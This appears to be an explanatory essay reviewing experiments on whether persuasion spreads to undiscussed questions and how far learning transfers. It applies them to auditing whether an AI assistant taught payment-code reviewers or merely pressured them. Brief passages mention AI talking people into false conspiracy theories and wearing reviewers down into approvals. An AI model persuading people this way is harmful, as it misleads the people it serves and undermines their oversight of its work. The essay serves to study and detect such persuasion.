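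If the conversation makes her keener to approve the change, she may raise her ratings of its welcome consequences just because she hopes for them. A constant tendency to hope for the best isn't a problem, because it raises her ratings both before and after the conversation. The company should therefore pair each welcome consequence with an unwelcome one that follows from the same verdict. For example, if change 17 can never charge a customer twice, complaints are unlikely to rise, but the change also probably doesn't need the duplicate-payment check that her team spent a month building. Someone reasoning from A should raise both ratings in proportion to the changes her beliefs imply. If she raises only the rating for the welcome consequence, wishful thinking is a better explanation than reasoning from A.

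Reviewers will not all welcome the same consequences, and one may be glad to lose the duplicate-payment check. The company should ask a few pilot reviewers how they would feel about each consequence before finalizing the pairs.

### Consequences the conversation covered without stating

The assistant may effectively answer the probe question without mentioning complaints. If it tells the reviewer that "customers won't notice any difference", she can easily conclude that complaints won't rise. The probe then measures whether she accepted that remark, and is much weaker evidence of whether she inferred anything from her verdict on change 17.

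We can't tell from the reviewer's memory whether this happened. Loken and Weyer (1983), in *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions*, gave 160 undergraduates a questionnaire of statements of the form "X implies Y". Some versions contained a whole syllogism (A implies B, B implies C, A implies C), while others omitted one or more of its statements. The students later had to say which statements had appeared. Students who had reported their beliefs in the other statements of a syllogism were substantially more likely to wrongly recognize the missing one. This was true whether the missing statement was a premise or the conclusion, and having seen the same concepts before didn't fully explain it.

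Loken and Weyer partly attribute their result to syllogistic reasoning, which would mean that the students supplied the missing statement themselves. A reviewer may therefore remember the assistant saying something that she inferred herself. If the company dropped every probe that she remembered discussing, it might discard the best evidence that the change had spread.

The company should use the transcript instead. Two people who have not seen the probe results can mark each consequence as stated, as following in one obvious step from something the assistant said about another matter, or as absent. The main analysis should use only the consequences marked absent. This will remove different probes for each exposed reviewer, so the company should pair each one with a reference overseer and drop the same probes for both. Otherwise, the two groups would answer different questions, some of which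 may be easier to agree with.

Writing several probes for each change leaves enough to analyse after these exclusions. The company could also instruct the assistant to avoid discussing the consequences on its list, but it would then be testing a more guarded assistant than the one its reviewers will use at work.

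## What persuasion experiments found on undiscussed questions

The company can conclude little from a propagation ratio of 0.25 until it knows what ratio is typical. If people who change their minds on one question usually revise their views on neighbouring questions too, a reviewer who revises only the discussed cases is unusual, and the company has some reason to be suspicious of the conversation. If people seldom revise their views on neighbouring questions, her behaviour is typical.

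Political scientists use the term *dynamic constraint* for when a change in one opinion causes a change in a related one. The idea goes back to a 1964 essay by Philip Converse, who contrasted it with *static constraint*, the degree to which one of a person's opinions predicts their others at a given moment. Either can exist without the other. People who take every opinion from the same party will have opinions that predict one another, even if changing one wouldn't change the rest. And an argument might move two opinions by the same amount in everybody, leaving them as weakly correlated as before. Converse thought ordinary voters had little constraint of either kind, but he had no direct evidence about the dynamic kind. Getting that evidence requires changing one opinion and checking whether the others change too.

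### Four opinion pieces and sixteen questions

Coppock and Green did this with newspaper opinion pieces in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022). Participants read one of four pieces or joined a control group, then answered sixteen policy questions, four on each piece's subject. The pieces took libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and bank regulation. All four criticized government waste, bureaucracy or interference in markets, so a reader convinced by the piece on veterans' health care had some reason to reconsider transport funding.

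Coppock and Green ran the experiment on workers from the online marketplace MTurk, on an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance, and on participants from the survey supplier Lucid. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations and the average correlation between a participant's opinions on different issues.

| Sample | Participants | Effect on the piece's own issue | Effect on the other issues | Correlation across issues |
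|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Of the 48 effects on a piece's own issue, 39 were statistically significant. Of the 144 effects on other issues, nine were significant, about seven would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Effects on other issues might take time to appear, since belief in the unmentioned conclusions in McGuire's experiment took a week to catch up. But when Coppock and Green questioned participants again after ten days and after a month, opinions on the other issues still had not moved, while the effects on the pieces' own issues had shrunk but remained significant.

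Across the three samples combined, the article estimated that a piece's effect on other issues was 1.4% of its effect on the issue it discussed. *Errata*, a correction note on Coppock's website, changes this estimate to −1.7% but leaves the 95% confidence interval at −8% to 6%. The conclusion stays the same because both estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The elite sample is the closest of the three to a team of professional reviewers. Its members' opinions were much more consistent with one another than other people's were, yet a change in one opinion was hardly more likely to spread to the rest. The payment company should therefore not assume that a reviewer whose first verdicts follow a consistent pattern will apply a new argument consistently to undiscussed questions.

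The experiment's near-zero figure may not apply to the reviewer's twenty related cases. The four questions on a piece's own issue generally moved together, and the twenty cases depend on exactly the same argument about labels as the ten she discussed. They may therefore be more like four questions about railways than like one question about railways and another about banks. The near-zero figure is a better guide to her verdicts on changes that share only a broad theme with the discussed ones, such as "engineers worry too much about rare failures".

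### What the pattern rules out

Coppock and Green wanted to know whether opinion change passes through a belief system, by which they mean a set of principles or group loyalties that shapes several opinions at once. Nobody can observe a belief system directly, so they reasoned from a diagram with four elements: some information (Z), the belief system (I), the opinion the information is about (A) and another opinion (B). Six arrows are possible:

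- Z → I, Z → A and Z → B
- I → A and I → B
- A → B

They assume that the researcher controls who receives the information, that opinions don't change the belief system, and that B does not influence A. They also assume that a belief system that shapes either opinion shapes both. The arrows I → A and I → B must then appear together or not at all, which leaves five independent choices and 2⁵ = 32 possible diagrams.

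If the information changes A but not B, the arrow Z → A must be present, and Z → B and A → B must be absent. The information also can't have changed A through the belief system, because that would have changed B too. Only three of the 32 diagrams meet these conditions.

If both opinions change, the conclusion is much weaker. The change may have spread through the belief system, the new opinion on A may have led directly to the new opinion on B, or the information may have been relevant to B from the start. Similarly, if the reviewer approves more of the related cases, the company can't conclude that she reasoned from a principle, because the assistant might have said something that applied directly to those cases.

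Coppock and Green point out a gap in the first inference. The people whose opinions are easiest to move may have the loosest belief systems. Someone with tightly organized views might carry a change over to all of them, but an opinion piece may never change their view on A.

Another gap, which matters more for the payment company, is the assumption that a reason affecting only one of the two opinions doesn't count as a belief system. A reader might conclude from the piece on veterans that the government runs hospitals badly, but see no connection to railways. That reader would show no dynamic constraint, but would still have changed their mind for a reason. So the diagrams can rule out a broad principle without showing that the change was shallow.

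### Closer questions and weaker links

Many people would see the subjects of the four opinion pieces as separate, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related ones. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954 people. Participants then answered four questions about officials with religious objections to same-sex marriage, a ban on such marriages, and prayer in schools. Support for constitutional amendments banning same-sex marriage and requiring daily school prayer rose slightly in both samples, but not significantly. The only significant change was in the replication, where support for excusing the officials fell by about four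 percentage points, contrary to expectation.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra words change the question. Someone who has always thought that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't would give a different answer to each version without having changed their mind, so there would be no change of opinion to spread to other questions.

The third test more plausibly changed a belief. Coppock and Green repeated an experiment by Trump and White, who showed people graphs of income inequality in the United States. The graphs showed the same data, but one had a vertical scale from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, and the other was zoomed in, which made the rise look dramatic. The zoomed-in graph made people more likely to believe that inequality had increased, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the replication. Belief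 that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard units in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither fall was statistically significant.

The psychologists' arithmetic from the previous section gives another possible explanation for this result. Suppose people who become convinced that inequality has risen should, by their own standards, rate the system 0.3 units less fair. If a graph convinces 23% of participants, the average rating should fall by only 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.07 units, which is what the replication found. A small average change could therefore mean that participants saw a weak connection between the two beliefs and fully adjusted their fairness ratings, or that they saw a strong connection and didn't adjust them at all. Researchers can't tell how large the change should have been unless they ask participants beforehand how they connect the two beliefs.

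Coppock and Green mention several other experiments with narrow effects. Arguments against wasteful spending in one area did little to change views on spending in other areas, and contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes without changing views on immigration policy. Raising people's trust in government did not change how much redistribution they wanted. In each experiment, a critic could again ask how strongly the participants themselves linked the two things.

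### Telling people about the connection

Keskintürk tested whether pointing out a connection helps a change to spread, in a preregistered experiment with 2,414 Americans that he describes in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*. His explanation treats looking for inconsistencies as work. Let ρᵢ be the belief that has just changed and ρⱼ a related one, both measured from 0 to 1. Leaving them inconsistent has a cost of λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)², where λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person. Searching one's memory and bringing the two into line costs k, and a cue from outside multiplies this by some c below 1. The person searches only if

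λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck

Because the gap is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty for inconsistency. Under this model, a small change on the discussed question won't spread at all, while a large one may spread completely. A cue should make spread begin at a smaller gap.

In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, Keskintürk showed participants either the zoomed inequality graph or an animation about social mobility, with or without a sentence saying that some experts think the two may be linked. A fifth group served as the control. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but did not significantly change beliefs about the other, even with the added sentence. With that sentence, the effects on the other subject were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so the experiment doesn't rule out that it helped somewhat. When participants were shown their own answers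 on the two subjects, most considered them consistent, which fits the possibility that many saw no strong link to begin with. Keskintürk concludes that belief updating may largely stay within one domain.

Coppock and Green did find an effect with a blunter reminder. They selected people who had said they preferred a smaller government with fewer services but wanted more spending on education, or the reverse. They told a random half of these people about the contradiction and asked about education again. They then averaged answers to later questions about pensions, health care, defence and foreign aid on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything). Among people who preferred a smaller government, the reminder lowered support for spending by 0.17 points, and by 0.15 in a replication. Among the few who preferred a larger government, support rose, as expected, but the change was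 not statistically significant.

Keskintürk's reminder told people that experts saw a possible connection, without saying what followed from it, whereas Coppock and Green's told people that they had contradicted themselves, which most people would want to avoid doing again. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians and activists come to have such consistent opinions because colleagues and commentators criticize them whenever they are inconsistent.

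A payment company could produce the same effect by accident. If a manager points out to a reviewer that she approved change 17 but rejected change 31, which works the same way, the reviewer may approve every similar change from then on. The manager's remark, rather than the AI discussion, would have caused the wider shift in her verdicts. The company should give reference overseers the same remarks as exposed ones, and record those remarks.

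### Where opinions did move together

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) obtained a more positive result in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They first surveyed Americans on many attitudes and used the answers to draw a network in which attitudes that go together are close to each other. Before the second survey, they preregistered predictions about which attitudes would move when they changed a particular one. They then tried to change attitudes to terrorism or banking in one experiment with 3,004 people, and to crime or banking in another with 2,999. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

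This is hard to reconcile with the elite sample, in which opinions that went together did not move together. The distance between opinions may explain part of the difference, since Coppock and Green also expect change to spread between opinions that are nearly identical. But by their reasoning, movement in neighbouring attitudes doesn't prove that the first change caused it, because a message about terrorism, for example, may directly change attitudes to border security. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that changes in the target attitude statistically accounted for changes elsewhere, but that kind of analysis is valid only if nothing else moved both.

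The payment company can use the method whichever interpretation is right. It can use all the reviewers' first verdicts to find which changes they tend to approve or reject together, and from that predict which other changes a new verdict will spread to. It can compare those predictions with the engineers' piles. If verdicts spread to changes that reviewers habitually treat alike, but not to those that share the principle about labels, habit is a better explanation than understanding.

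In a field experiment published in 2016, which Coppock and Green call an interesting exception, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that canvassers' doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. The two issues are closely related, and a conversation that made voters less hostile to both groups would have this effect even if voters inferred nothing about one policy from the other. The finding that matters for an AI assistant is that conversation about one issue can change opinions on another.

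Moral counterexamples are a different kind of exception. The psychologists Horne, Powell and Hummel found that a single counterexample could lead people to revise a moral belief. Philosophers use counterexamples this way. The listener judges one case, sees that a general principle gives the wrong answer there, and doubts the principle. The change spreads from a case to a rule, whereas with the opinion pieces it had to spread from one issue to another. People also find it hard to overlook a rule they have explicitly stated and then doubted. At the payment company, a change in the reviewer's judgment might spread further if the assistant asked her to state her rule about resending before discussing any exceptions.

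### Undiscussed conspiracy theories after an AI conversation

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the first experiment, 774 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. About 60% of them then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and told to argue them out of the theory. The rest talked to it about an unrelated subject. Participants also rated their belief in fifteen well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation.

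Belief in the discussed theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. To measure spread to other conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues used the fifteen listed theories, leaving out any that matched the one a participant had discussed. Average belief in these fell by 3.05 points after the argument and rose by 1.64 in the control group. The net change was −3.05 − 1.64 = −4.69 points, about 28% as large as the change for the discussed theory.

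That figure is much higher than anything from the opinion pieces, but it is a rough estimate. More than a third of the net change comes from the control group's rise, which had no obvious cause. If the control group had not changed, the ratio would be 0.18.

The discussed theory also had more room to fall than the others. Participants had to rate it at 50 or above to enter the study, while their average rating of the fifteen others was below 40. Among the listed theories that a participant had believed beforehand, ratings fell 9.39 points after the argument and 3.32 points in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, since nobody had argued with them. Subtracting it leaves a net fall of 6.07 points, for a ratio of 0.36.

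Neither figure is a propagation ratio. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked has only a weak reason to doubt a theory about vaccines, and Costello and colleagues did not ask participants how they connected such theories. Spread of 28% might therefore be less than participants' beliefs required, or much more.

Two months later, belief in the discussed theory had not rebounded significantly, and belief in the other theories was still 2.46 points below where it started. In a second experiment, participants became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory they had discussed. Their intentions to join protests supporting it did not fall significantly, though few had intended to join any.

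### Three conspiracies that really happened

After an AI argued against one conspiracy theory, some participants may have given lower ratings to everything on the list. To check, Costello and colleagues had included three true conspiracies among the false ones, and belief in these should not have fallen: the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, a Pentagon plan called Operation Northwoods, and one involving the tobacco industry.

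Their supplement analyses the three using *discernment*, the average rating of the true conspiracies minus that of the false ones. The argument improved discernment by 1.46 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 2.95), just short of statistical significance. Costello and colleagues describe this as in the expected direction.

This result is less reassuring when compared with the 4.69-point fall in belief in the false theories. If belief in the true ones had not fallen, discernment should have improved by about 4.7 points, which is well outside the interval. An improvement of only 1.46 points implies that belief in the true ones fell by about 3.2 points, roughly two thirds as much as belief in the false ones. This is only an estimate, because the two figures come from different statistical models, but it suggests that most of the spread was a general loss of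 belief in everything on the list, whether true or false.

The loss of belief in the true items has possible innocent explanations. Costello and colleagues note that mixing three true items with fifteen false ones may have led people to answer them all alike. Someone who had never heard of Operation Northwoods had no way to tell that it was one of the true ones, and becoming more sceptical of unfamiliar plots in general is not unreasonable. Still, participants who had learned to weigh evidence better should have lost less belief in the true items. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar shortfall over a longer period.

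The AI's arguments were more selective on the theories participants discussed with it. About 1.2% of participants in the second experiment, only about twenty people, had named a conspiracy that really happened. Their belief in it rose by a statistically insignificant 6.5 points, but this change differed significantly from everyone else's. The AI could present evidence about the claim under discussion, but nobody supplied evidence about the claims on the list, so participants had only a general impression to go on. In the payment company's study, the six changes that resend for three days serve the same purpose as the true conspiracies on the list.

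### Later events and other political issues

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. In two experiments, an AI argued with people who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both experiments began within days of the event. Compared with an irrelevant chat, the conversations lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death.

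Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on his property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Costello and colleagues surveyed the earlier participants about this incident. Those who had argued with the AI were less likely to think that only a select few would ever know the truth about it (an odds ratio of 0.52), or that the truth would stay hidden from most people (0.48). An earlier abstract of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. That overstates the result if such beliefs were common. For example, if 60% of the control group held the belief, an odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that about 43% of the AI group held it, whereas "half as likely" would mean 30%.

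The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about an attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan, had less favourable results. This time Costello and colleagues preregistered the analysis. Among 872 people who returned, those who had argued with the AI about Kirk scored only 0.46 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the church attack, with an interval from 3.30 points lower to 2.37 points higher. They scored 3.33 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups control world events, but the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

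The results may differ because a second attempt on the same man's life has much more in common with the first than a church attack has with Kirk's murder. Costello and colleagues offer another explanation, that fewer people held conspiracy theories about the church attack, which left less belief to reduce. The null result is also imprecise. If 28% of the Kirk effect had spread to the church attack, it would have lowered belief by about 2 points, which lies inside the interval.

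Political stances on undiscussed issues seem to change less than undiscussed conspiracy beliefs. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, ran a preregistered experiment with 527 Americans, most of whom argued with GPT-5.1 about postal voting, public health policy, unions or oil and gas drilling. When participants defended their own view and the AI opposed it, they moved towards the AI's side by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who wrote an essay defending their view without an AI. Their stances on the three issues they hadn't discussed did not change.

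Participants also became warmer towards people who disagreed with them on the discussed issue. When they considered a new issue two weeks later, they did not show this extra warmth. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether it had faded or had applied only to opponents on the first issue.

The lack of spread makes sense here, because a good argument about postal ballots gives people no reason to change their minds about oil drilling. Someone who changed their mind on both after discussing one would be harder to trust than someone who didn't. Zhu and colleagues mention the finding in their discussion section without giving its size, so readers can't tell how much spread the experiment would have detected.

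### The rate of spread an auditor should expect

The table puts the available figures side by side. Each is the change on undiscussed questions divided by the change on the discussed one.

| Undiscussed questions | Source | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Policy issues sharing a broad theme | Coppock and Green, as corrected | −2% (−8% to 6%) |
| Conspiracy theories about an unconnected later event | Costello and colleagues, 2026 | About 7% (−34% to 47%) |
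| Other well-known conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | About 28% |
| The same, counting only those believed beforehand | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | About 36% |

The ratio in the second row uses an effect of 7 points as its denominator. This is midway between the effects measured against an irrelevant chat and against a list of facts, because the follow-up pooled those two groups. The ratio's interval does not account for the uncertainty in that effect.

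Without better evidence, an auditor might expect almost none of a change to spread to cases that share only a theme with the discussed ones, and about a quarter of it to spread to cases of the same general kind. When a conclusion follows directly from what someone has accepted, McGuire's experiment suggests that half the implied change appears at once and perhaps the full change later. The reviewer's twenty related cases probably fall between cases of the same general kind and direct implications. None of these experiments involved people judging work in their own profession, so the company's own memo readers will give a better baseline than these figures.

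Even a 28% spread would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, the conversations raised approvals of discussed changes by 21 points, so a 28% spread would be about 6 points. With thirty resending changes, the company would need around a thousand reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it. A typical study would find no significant spread, whether the assistant had taught the reviewers something or worn them down.

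People therefore ordinarily change their minds only on the cases discussed, so a change limited to those cases is only slight evidence of shallow persuasion. The opinion pieces still affected readers a month later, including readers who worked in politics, but their influence was limited to one issue. Facts can also produce local change. In the experiments described earlier, Costello and colleagues found that the AI lost most of its effect without evidence, but remained about as persuasive when it announced its aim, framed the exchange as a debate or tried only to inform. Participants whose beliefs fell furthest also tended to have had conversations with more factual argument, rather than more rapport or storytelling. Evidence produced most of the change on the discussed theory, and evidence about one theory mostly doesn't bear on others.

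Suppose 70% of reviewers who learned something would show no detectable change on related cases, and 90% of reviewers who only gave in to pressure would show none. A company that began with even odds and then saw a purely local change in a reviewer's verdicts should raise its estimate that she gave in from 50% to only 56%. If it saw a change on the related cases instead, it should raise its estimate that she learned something to 75%. That 75% assumes there are no other explanations, but a general drop in belief can spread to true and false claims alike, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that AI can also talk people into false theories.

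## How far real learning carries to new cases

If people who really learn something usually apply it elsewhere, a change confined to the discussed cases would be stronger evidence of shallow persuasion. Psychologists have been testing for this since the start of the twentieth century under the name *transfer*, which means using something learned on one task or case on a different one. In most of their experiments, the lesson was sound and people had plainly learned it, so the results show how far the payment company could expect a reviewer who had learned something to apply it to other cases.

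### Guessing the size of paper shapes

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes training six people to judge areas by eye. Each person first estimated the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular figures. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after every guess, and retook the first test. The table shows each person's average error after training as a percentage of their average error before it, so a figure above 100 means they got worse.

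| Person | Rectangles | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 42 | 75 |

The median error fell by about half on rectangles and by about a fifth on the other shapes. In the clearest case of narrow learning, W.'s error fell by about three quarters on rectangles but rose on circles and triangles of the same size. Anyone who had tested W. only on circles would have concluded that the training had failed.

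Be. improved even more on the other shapes than on rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth explain that Be. had noticed a constant error in the practice guesses and made a habit of correcting for it, which helps with any shape. They concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements", which they took to include ideas and habits like Be.'s. This broad definition makes the theory hard to refute unless someone decides beforehand what two tasks share, as the payment company's engineers do when they sort the changes into piles.

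In a later experiment in the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them on other pairs of letters before and after. Accuracy improved most on *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. In a separate trial, one person's errors in marking other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50 after about 250 minutes of marking verbs, while another person's fell from 15 to 4 after 90 minutes.

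Eight people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. They took 5% to 14% less time on the second attempt and missed more words. Without this early control group, some of the trained group's speed gain would have looked like transfer. The area experiment had no such group, and Thorndike and Woodworth called their own experiments rough.

### A general, a tumour and a hint

People may also learn something that would help with a new problem and never think to use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, showed this with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In one experiment, only 8% of students thought of this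 unaided.

Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. When students could look at this story and knew it might help, 76% proposed using several rays from different directions. Among students given a story in which the general divides his army to put on a parade, 49% did.

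In the next version, students memorized three stories for what seemed to be a memory test, with the story about the general in the middle. After a short break they tried the tumour puzzle. Twelve of them read in their instructions that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of these solved the puzzle. Of the fifteen whose instructions didn't mention a hint, three proposed the solution, two of them incompletely. Both groups had remembered the story about the general about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Twelve of the fifteen later said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

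The students without the hint therefore did only slightly better than people who had never read the story, although they knew it nearly by heart. The groups were small, but the difference between 92% and 20% is too large to attribute to chance. When students memorized only the one story, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint, and the total rose to 76% after a hint. Pedone et al. (2001) reviewed this work and a 1983 follow-up, and put the usual solution rates at about 10% without a story and 30% with a story but no hint. Roughly another 50% solved the puzzle once they were told to use the story.

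Students applied mistaken ideas to a new problem about as often as sound ones. In another experiment, they had to come up with their own ways for the general to take the fortress. Twenty-two suggested sending small groups down different roads, and nine of these (41%) then solved the tumour puzzle the same way. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, and ten of these (42%) then proposed spreading the rays over time, which doesn't work because the healthy tissue would still receive as much radiation as the tumour.

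Reading a helpful story also narrowed the range of solutions people considered. Protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive was suggested by 28% of the students who had read no story, but by only 2% of those who had read about the attack on the fortress. Similarly, a reviewer with the argument about labels fresh in her mind may stop looking for other faults in a resending change.

The company should be careful about applying these percentages to its reviewer. Going from a fortress to a tumour is a much bigger step than going from one resending change to another, which suggests the reviewer should do better than 30%. On the other hand, the students knew they had a puzzle to solve, while the reviewer reads a long piece of code in which nothing marks where the lesson applies.

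### Grading how far away a related case is

Researchers have disagreed for a century about how common transfer is. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame much of the disagreement on comparisons between unlike studies. They describe nine dimensions along which a new task can be near to or far from the original one, and argue against estimating a single rate for "far transfer". Six of the dimensions concern the setting, and the table applies these six to a reviewer who learned about labels by discussing code alone at her desk.

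| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another payment request | A hotel booking that the software sends twice |
| Physical context | Same desk and screen | A client's office |
| Time | Same afternoon | Six months later |
| Purpose | Another session of the study | Ordinary work with a release due that day |
| Social context | Judging alone | A team meeting |
| Form | Code | A spoken description of a planned change |

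The other three dimensions concern the lesson itself. The first is what kind of thing the reviewer learned, such as a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is how her performance should change, whether in speed, accuracy or approach to the code. The third is how much she has to do from memory. Carrying out a step when asked is easier than realizing unprompted that it is needed.

The tumour puzzle was far from the story in knowledge domain but near in most other ways, since students read the story and tried the puzzle on paper in one session. The rectangles and circles were near each other in almost every way, but the training still carried over only partly. The company's twenty related cases are also near in every row of the table if she judges them a few days later at the same desk. If a change in her verdicts doesn't spread to those cases, that is stronger evidence that the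 change is local than if it doesn't spread to hotel bookings.

The company can have its engineers grade each related case on these dimensions when they sort the piles, then report the generalized change separately for near and far cases. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the engineers included. The grades also matter for deployment, because a study session at a quiet desk differs from ordinary work. She may apply a lesson to all twenty cases in the study and still not apply it to a change she reviews at six o'clock on the day of a release.

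### What makes a lesson carry further

Explaining a principle well is often not enough for people to apply it to a new case. In their follow-up, *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak first tried to help people draw a general lesson from a single story by having them either summarize it, read a statement of its principle or see a diagram of the principle. None of this helped much. When people read two stories with the same solution and described how they were alike, many worked out the principle themselves. The better their version of it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour puzzle, and Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that this was true both with and without a hint. The statements and diagrams also helped a great deal when people read two stories.

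A likely reason is that a single example doesn't show which of its details matter. In the story of the general, the mines and villages are as prominent as the troops' arrival from several directions. A second example with different details makes it easier to see what the two have in common.

This affects how much spread the company should expect. If a reviewer discusses one change with the assistant, the effect on her verdicts will probably be purely local, even if the explanation was excellent. Discussing ten changes should produce more spread, but only if she compares them. If the assistant goes through them one by one and answers her questions about each, she may get ten separate explanations and no general lesson.

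The company can test this by having the assistant end a random half of its conversations by asking the reviewer to compare two of the changes and say when the argument would fail. The best pair would be one change that stops resending after twelve hours and one that continues for three days, since they differ in the time limit. If approvals then move in the right direction on related cases only in that half, the other reviewers' approvals probably changed so narrowly because of how the assistant taught the lesson.

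Comparing examples may even help people with lessons they have half forgotten. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, point out that people usually apply an earlier case well once they remember it, but often fail to remember it in a new context. They report that identifying what examples have in common helps people recall past events with the same underlying structure. A reviewer who discussed labels in March might therefore benefit in June from comparing two new resending changes, even if nobody mentions the bank again.

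### Four weeks of judging news with an AI

These experiments taught people with stories and practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learn to spot fake news by discussing it with an AI. Of the 105 people they recruited online, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

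In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed these items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the AI. Rani and colleagues had removed the six of the 55 items that the AI got wrong, so its advice on the rest should nearly always have been right.

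Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21.3 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one kept it in 99%. But accuracy on new items immediately after the AI discussion was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the fall was on fake items.

The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill than the fall that has attracted the most attention, because participants had then been away from the AI for two weeks. Accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the decline was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with a large loss or no loss, but not with much improvement.

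Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall after the discussions came at least partly from short-term dependence on the AI or from mental fatigue. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and the unaided items came last. But fatigue would also have lowered the scores at the end of week 0, so it can explain the decline only if people tired sooner or cared less by the third session, which may well have happened. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no group that judged the same items on the same schedule without an AI. Such a group would have shown how much accuracy falls from boredom alone.

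If people had become more willing to call any item real, that wouldn't easily explain the result either. Their accuracy on real items would have risen as their accuracy on fake ones fell, but it stayed about the same.

The lack of improvement is less surprising given what the AI told people. Much of it was evidence about one headline, found by searching the web, and knowing that a particular photograph from Davos is fake doesn't help someone judge a photograph of a protest in San Francisco. Participants were mostly learning case-specific facts. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards without it (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse during the discussion. This finding is tentative, because Rani and colleagues examined many such correlations and this one was barely significant.

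Participants' own impressions did not show whether they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical and came to trust the AI more over the month. One of them said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to check a story against several sources, but the group as a whole was no better at telling real news from fake.

### Where lessons from AI have carried over, and where they have not

Other studies suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how much of the work the AI leaves to the person. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chat assistant, with a tutoring version or with no AI. Students with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than the no-AI group on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. The tutoring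 version used hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, but its students did only about as well on the exam as the no-AI group, so very little of the improvement carried over to work without the tutor.

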